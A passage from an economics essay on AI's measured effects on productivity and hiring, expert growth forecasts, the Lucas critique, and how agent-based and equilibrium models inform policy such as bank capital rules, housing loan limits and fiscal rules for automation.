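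Furman is more hopeful. In a July interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported in Feng's (2026) *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, he guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year. An effect that small is hard to detect in the official figures. In March 2026, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. This revision and a new quarter of data raised estimated average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent.

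Adoption is uneven, so some firms may be gaining more from AI than the average shows. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, while others have become less productive because they hired people to experiment with it. If a tenth of the economy became 10 per cent more productive and another tenth became 5 per cent less productive, total productivity would rise by only 0.5 per cent. As the second group learned to use AI well, growth would pick up even if AI stopped improving.

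Hiring may respond sooner. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely each firm's share price moved with weekly use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Firms with a link one standard deviation stronger later had 2.1 per cent lower growth in job advertisements over six months and 3.2 per cent lower growth over nine. Other uses of AI had no clear effect. Share prices may also reflect other differences between firms, and workers one firm does not hire may find jobs elsewhere, so these figures do not measure job losses across the economy.

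Small productivity gains at this stage are weak evidence against large ones later. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual order for a widely useful technology. Products first get better and cheaper, then adoption and investment grow, and only then do productivity gains become measurable. The American data fit that order, but they would look much the same if the eventual gains turned out to be modest.

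### Faster AI research

The effect on AI research is much larger. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many tests had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully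 check these conclusions.

This is direct evidence for the feedback in Davidson and colleagues' model, where better AI speeds up research on AI. But one year of data cannot distinguish a single doubling of speed from the start of continuing acceleration. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, AI would reach any given ability in half the time, but progress would not keep accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

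Firms still have to find uses for better AI models before GDP rises, but faster research already makes forecasts of AI's abilities go out of date sooner.

### What forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about US growth. They also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 (the "rapid scenario"). The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth, with a typical forecaster's 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

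| Group | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0%) |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0%) |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1%) |

For 2025 to 2029, each group's overall median was 2.4 or 2.5 per cent. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and before METR's report. They might well give the rapid scenario a higher chance now.

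A median doesn't show how likely extreme outcomes are. A forecaster who saw a one-in-seven chance that growth would reach 30 per cent a year could still report a median of 2.5 per cent, but their 90th percentile would have to be at least 30 per cent. The economists' 90th percentile was 7 per cent, so a typical economist gives explosive growth less than a one-in-ten chance even in the rapid scenario. The brackets don't reflect disagreement between forecasters, and some AI experts expected growth well above 10 per cent.

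Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive. This does not show which models the experts had in mind. An economist might give a range of 1 to 7 per cent because they trust one growth model but do not know how fast firms will adopt AI, or because they are unsure whether to trust a model with slow growth or one with fast growth. They might also give that range without using any model.

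Published estimates are even further apart, although none of the main ones is from an agent-based model. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and a scenario by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year. Acemoglu counts the tasks that firms can profitably automate soon, while Korinek assumes AI that can do nearly all work. An adaptive model would not remove that difference, because its modeller would also have to make assumptions about what AI can do.

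Forecasters could reveal more by answering narrower questions, such as how fast output would grow if machines took over half of today's tasks within ten years, and how many of the displaced workers would have new jobs by then. If two economists agreed about AI and its adoption but gave different answers, they would have to be using different models of the economy.

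## What the choice of model means for policy

A model that forecasts well can still be a poor guide to policy. A forecast for next year only needs recent patterns to last a little longer, but a new tax changes the conditions behind those patterns. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can be used to compare policies, because the rules people follow under one policy may change under another. Forecasting contests do not test for this problem, known as the Lucas critique.

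### When a policy changes behaviour

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs 100, the firm pays 14 per cent interest, and the machine loses 15 per cent of its value in a year. A year's use costs 114 − 85, or 29. A permanent 10 per cent credit lowers the price of new machines to 90 and the value of year-old ones to 76.5, so a year's use costs 26.1. But if the credit will end next year, the year-old machine will be worth 85 again, and a year's use costs only 17.6. The temporary credit lowers the cost about four times as much, so firms hurry to buy before it ends.

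Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit lasting a year on average, with average gaps of five years between credits, would raise investment by about 4.5 times as much as implied by the standard method, which treats every credit as permanent. His calculation assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and he conceded that a slower response would probably lower the figure.

Households also seem to treat temporary measures differently. In 2008 the US government sent people one-off tax rebates. *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy* (Taylor, 2013) estimated from monthly data that people spent about 21 cents of each extra dollar of ordinary income in the same month, but only 5 cents of each dollar of rebate, which is too little to distinguish from zero. But *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) combined the results of many studies and found that support for the critique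 vanished after discounting models of doubtful quality. Perhaps most policy changes are too small or too familiar to alter behaviour much.

Equilibrium modellers deal with the problem by recalculating people's best choices under the new policy. Farmer would instead use a learning algorithm to train simulated agents under the old policy, train them again under the new one, and assume that they switch from the first set of habits to the second. Some agents' rules need no retraining. For example, the bank in Farmer's model of borrowing follows international regulations, so a modeller can test a different regulation by changing the bank's rule. *ADAGE* (2025) goes further by presenting a program in which agents relearn as policy changes and a second layer adjusts the policy to their new behaviour.

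Retraining can give different answers depending on how people in the model learn. Suppose cheap loans make the farmers in the cobweb market respond more strongly to prices, which moves the market from the stable case described earlier to the unstable one. If farmers expect last season's price to continue, the price never settles, but if they average it with their own previous forecast, the price soon returns to equilibrium despite the loans.

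Even a single learning method can produce several kinds of behaviour. *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Coletta, 2024) replaced some of the rule-following firms in an existing model with firms that learned to maximise profit. The learning firms found three strategies, and which worked best depended on the level of competition and on how many other firms were learning. Adding more learning firms always raised output, but sometimes also increased instability.

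Models that assume rational expectations usually leave fewer possible outcomes than models that assume people learn. But this helps in predicting a policy's effects only if people understand the policy. Lucas thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out how firms had interpreted the American investment tax credit of 1962, because it was so new.

### Efficiency and spare capacity

Equilibrium modellers usually rank policies by welfare, meaning the satisfaction that households in the model can expect over their lifetimes. Adaptive modellers tend to distrust a ranking that depends on one set of probabilities. They favour spare capacity, tests across many scenarios, and policies that governments can revise.

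Suppose that under a lean policy an economy produces 100 in a normal year and 80 in a crisis year. Under a cautious policy, firms hold larger stocks, and output is 99 in a normal year and 95 in a crisis year. The lean policy gives higher average output if crises occur in fewer than one year in 16. If they occur in one year in 50, the cautious policy lowers average output by about 0.7. If they occur in one year in seven, it raises average output by about 1.3. A government that cannot tell which frequency is right might reasonably choose the cautious policy.

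An equilibrium modeller could do the same calculation, and could give crises extra weight because people dislike large losses. The two kinds of modeller disagree more fundamentally about whether the chance of a crisis is fixed. In the supply-network models described earlier, firms that cut their inventories make crises more likely for everyone, so a policy that looks efficient in calm years can raise the chance of a crisis, which its designers had assumed was fixed.

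Bouchaud proposes that whatever regulators and policymakers try to maximise should include an explicit measure of robustness to small disturbances, model errors and extreme events. This would raise costs in normal times, as Bouchaud accepts. But he does not say how much weight robustness should get, and with enough weight, almost any precaution would look worthwhile.

Bank regulation gives some idea of the trade-offs. Regulators can make banks build up extra capital in good times and let them use it in bad times. *The devil in the DeTail*, a European Central Bank working paper by Minnella, Pereira and Tereanu, compares this policy with a constant capital requirement in an agent-based model that produces its own credit cycles. In the model, releasing the extra capital in downturns kept more credit flowing and reduced severe defaults, especially among households. Building it up in upturns did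 little harm, because requirements rose gradually and mainly held back lending to firms already deep in debt. Credit downturns became shorter, but the cycle's swings shrank only modestly.

In the model, the authorities resolve failing banks without harming the wider economy, which probably understates the value of preventing failures. But Minnella and colleagues note that real banks were reluctant to use their spare capital during the pandemic, partly because they feared looking weak. Regulators may also misjudge how much capital banks need. Rebuilding Macroeconomics, a British research network, reports that tests of individual banks can underestimate the amount needed if they leave out how banks' reactions worsen a crisis.

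Hynes, Kirman and colleagues, in a chapter published by the OECD, reject forecasting by extrapolation altogether. They argue that the economy keeps evolving rather than converging on a steady state, so neither past trends nor the behaviour of a typical person can show where it is going. This goes too far, because although extrapolation worked badly for countries in the middle of a boom, Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs were about as accurate as their formula implied. Agent-based modellers also take their rules from past data, so they would need another source of information if the past were no guide. The argument is more convincing as a reason to plan for several outcomes.

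### Models that governments have used

The best-known policy advice from an agent-based model comes from a model of the Washington housing market. *Getting at Systemic Risk via an Agent-Based Model of the Housing Market* (Geanakoplos, Axtell and colleagues, 2012) reported early results suggesting that the boom and bust of 1997 to 2007 was due largely to changes in how much people could borrow against a house. In the full model, up to 100,000 simulated households decided each month whether to rent or buy, and they expected recent price trends to continue for a while.

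The team then changed one condition at a time. In Farmer's account, the bubble almost disappeared when banks kept to the lending standards of 1997, when most loans had a fixed interest rate and a deposit of at least 20 per cent. Keeping interest rates at their initial high level only dampened the bubble. Axtell, Farmer and colleagues had earlier concluded that tighter interest rate policy would have done little.

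Deposit requirements might matter more than interest rates because they can have a larger effect on how much a family can borrow. A family with savings of $40,000 can buy a house for $200,000 if the deposit is 20 per cent and for $800,000 if it is 5 per cent, provided the bank accepts its income. If the interest rate on a 30-year loan falls from 7 to 5.5 per cent, the same monthly payment supports a loan only 17 per cent larger.

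The modellers took the lending terms from historical records, so the experiment does not explain why banks relaxed their standards. A legal limit might also have worked less well in practice than in the experiment, since borrowers might have found lenders outside the rules. The modellers also had little data on rents, which affect whether people rent or buy.

The Bank of England helped to develop a simpler successor. According to Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, this model added buy-to-let landlords, and researchers have since adapted it to Denmark, Italy and Spain. In these models, limiting loans relative to income or house value dampens swings in lending and prices and reduces defaults. The limits affect first-time buyers more than others, and limits on home owners' loans can shift activity towards landlords. The Bank used its model, along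 with other evidence, to assess the risks from buy-to-let lending.

Other central banks have gone further. Hungary's central bank has a model that includes all four million of the country's households, and has used it to study loan limits, family support and higher utility bills. The Bank of Canada was the first to give agent-based models a formal place in its modelling strategy, as specialised tools for questions its main models cannot handle. In *Making a breach*, Plassard counts four agent-based models at the Bank of England since 2008.

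Borsos and five colleagues cite research from 24 central banks, but name only five that have publicly reported using adaptive models in policy work. They also define the models broadly enough to include stress tests and maps of how losses spread between banks. All six researchers work at central banks, and several helped build models in the survey. Their evidence shows that central banks find the models useful as a supplement, mostly for financial stability, but not that the models improved decisions. They acknowledge that the models are not yet widely used to set interest rates.

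Detailed models can show losses that do not appear in national totals. Researchers at the Hungarian central bank simulated a 20 per cent cut in emissions using records of which firms supply which. Targeting the largest emitters eliminated 28 per cent of jobs, compared with 2 per cent for the best choice of firms. The gap would probably be smaller if firms had time to find new suppliers.

Farmer's team also advised the UK government during the pandemic. Besides accurately forecasting output, the team compared several ways of reopening the economy, using a simple model of infections to estimate deaths. It concluded that the least bad option was to keep open the industries that supply other firms and close those that deal directly with customers. In the simulation, this option caused only a small increase in deaths and relatively little economic damage. The government adopted this policy, though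 it may have had other reasons.

### Opposite politics from the same theory

People with opposite political views cite complexity in support of them. AIER, an American institute that favours free markets, sees it as a warning against central direction, because nobody can be sure how an intervention will turn out. It cites Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, whereas prices and profits pass it on. But it does not claim that free markets lead to an ideal outcome, and it accepts that governments should set the rules that markets operate under. Hynes and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that deregulation helps, because deregulation is an attempt to make the economy resemble a model that no longer describes it.

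Arthur's work on increasing returns can support an active industrial policy. In the earlier example, everyone adopts technology A, which is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter. Technology B starts at 8 but gains 0.5. A government could pay the first four adopters of B the difference between B and an unused A, which is 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, or 5 in total. B is then worth as much as an unused A, and after a token payment to the fifth adopter, everyone else chooses B without being paid. The twentieth adopter gets 17.5 from B instead of 11.9 from A.

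If officials were wrong and B gained only 0.1 with each adopter, they would have to pay 20 people a total of 21, and everyone would end up with a technology worth 2 less than A would have been. Arthur's theory explains how a small early push can have a large and lasting effect, so good and bad choices both matter more. Whether the theory supports intervention depends on what officials can find out in time.

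Equilibrium models can support different political views of the state's role in the economy. *Expecting Robert Lucas* describes Lucas's programme as an attempt to remove the state's discretion to manage the economy, at least in economic theory, by allowing only fixed policy rules. But other equilibrium models justify intervention. In Romer's model, for example, too few people do research, so a subsidy can raise growth.

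### Planning for automation

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a median growth forecast of 3.5 per cent a year for the late 2040s if AI advanced rapidly, with a typical range from 1 to 7 per cent. Suppose a government with debt equal to a year's GDP plans on 3.5 per cent growth and pays 3 per cent interest after inflation. It can then run a deficit of 0.5 per cent of GDP, excluding interest, and keep its debt at about 100 per cent of GDP. If it sticks to this plan for 20 years but growth is only 1 per cent, its debt reaches 160 per cent of GDP. If growth is 7 per cent, debt falls to 54 per cent, although interest rates would probably rise with growth and reduce the gain.

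Alternatively, the government could set its deficit each year according to average growth over the previous three years. If growth fell from 3.5 to 1 per cent, debt would rise by only about 5 per cent of GDP before the budget had adjusted. But the government would have to cut spending or raise taxes by 2.5 per cent of GDP within a few years, which in a slump would put more people out of work. It could therefore suspend the rule while unemployment is rising, but the suspension would need a limit, because automation might keep unemployment high for many years.

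Benefits could respond to employment in the same way, for example by lasting longer when many people have been out of work for over six months. National figures may hide differences between occupations, though. In Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' model of job changes, dispatchers fared much worse than pharmacy aides, despite facing the same risk of automation. A rule based on each occupation's rate would help the dispatchers even if the national rate hardly moved.

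Taxes may need a rule too, since most governments rely heavily on taxing wages. Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of income from capital. If wages fall from two-thirds to half of all income, tax revenue falls from 25 to 22.5 per cent of GDP. Raising the tax on capital income to 20 per cent would restore the lost revenue. The Lucas critique applies because firms that expect this increase might invest less or move elsewhere before it happens. An agent-based model with fixed investment rules would leave out that response.

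Rules of this kind appeal to both camps for different reasons. Adaptive modellers like policies that respond to events nobody foresaw. Lucas thought economists could assess the effects of tax rules against booms and slumps well, as long as the rules were stable and people understood them. These aims can conflict, because rules are harder to understand when the government keeps revising them. As a compromise, the government could announce in advance what will trigger a change and when it will review the rule itself.

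Statisticians also publish growth figures after a delay and then revise them. Waiting for reliable figures matters little for public debt if growth turns out faster than expected, but people who lose their jobs cannot wait years for help. A rule also cannot replace every forecast, because power stations and medical training programmes take years to complete, and governments must decide on them before faster growth appears in the statistics. They can still buy land and grid connections for several power stations, build one, and decide on the others as demand becomes clearer.
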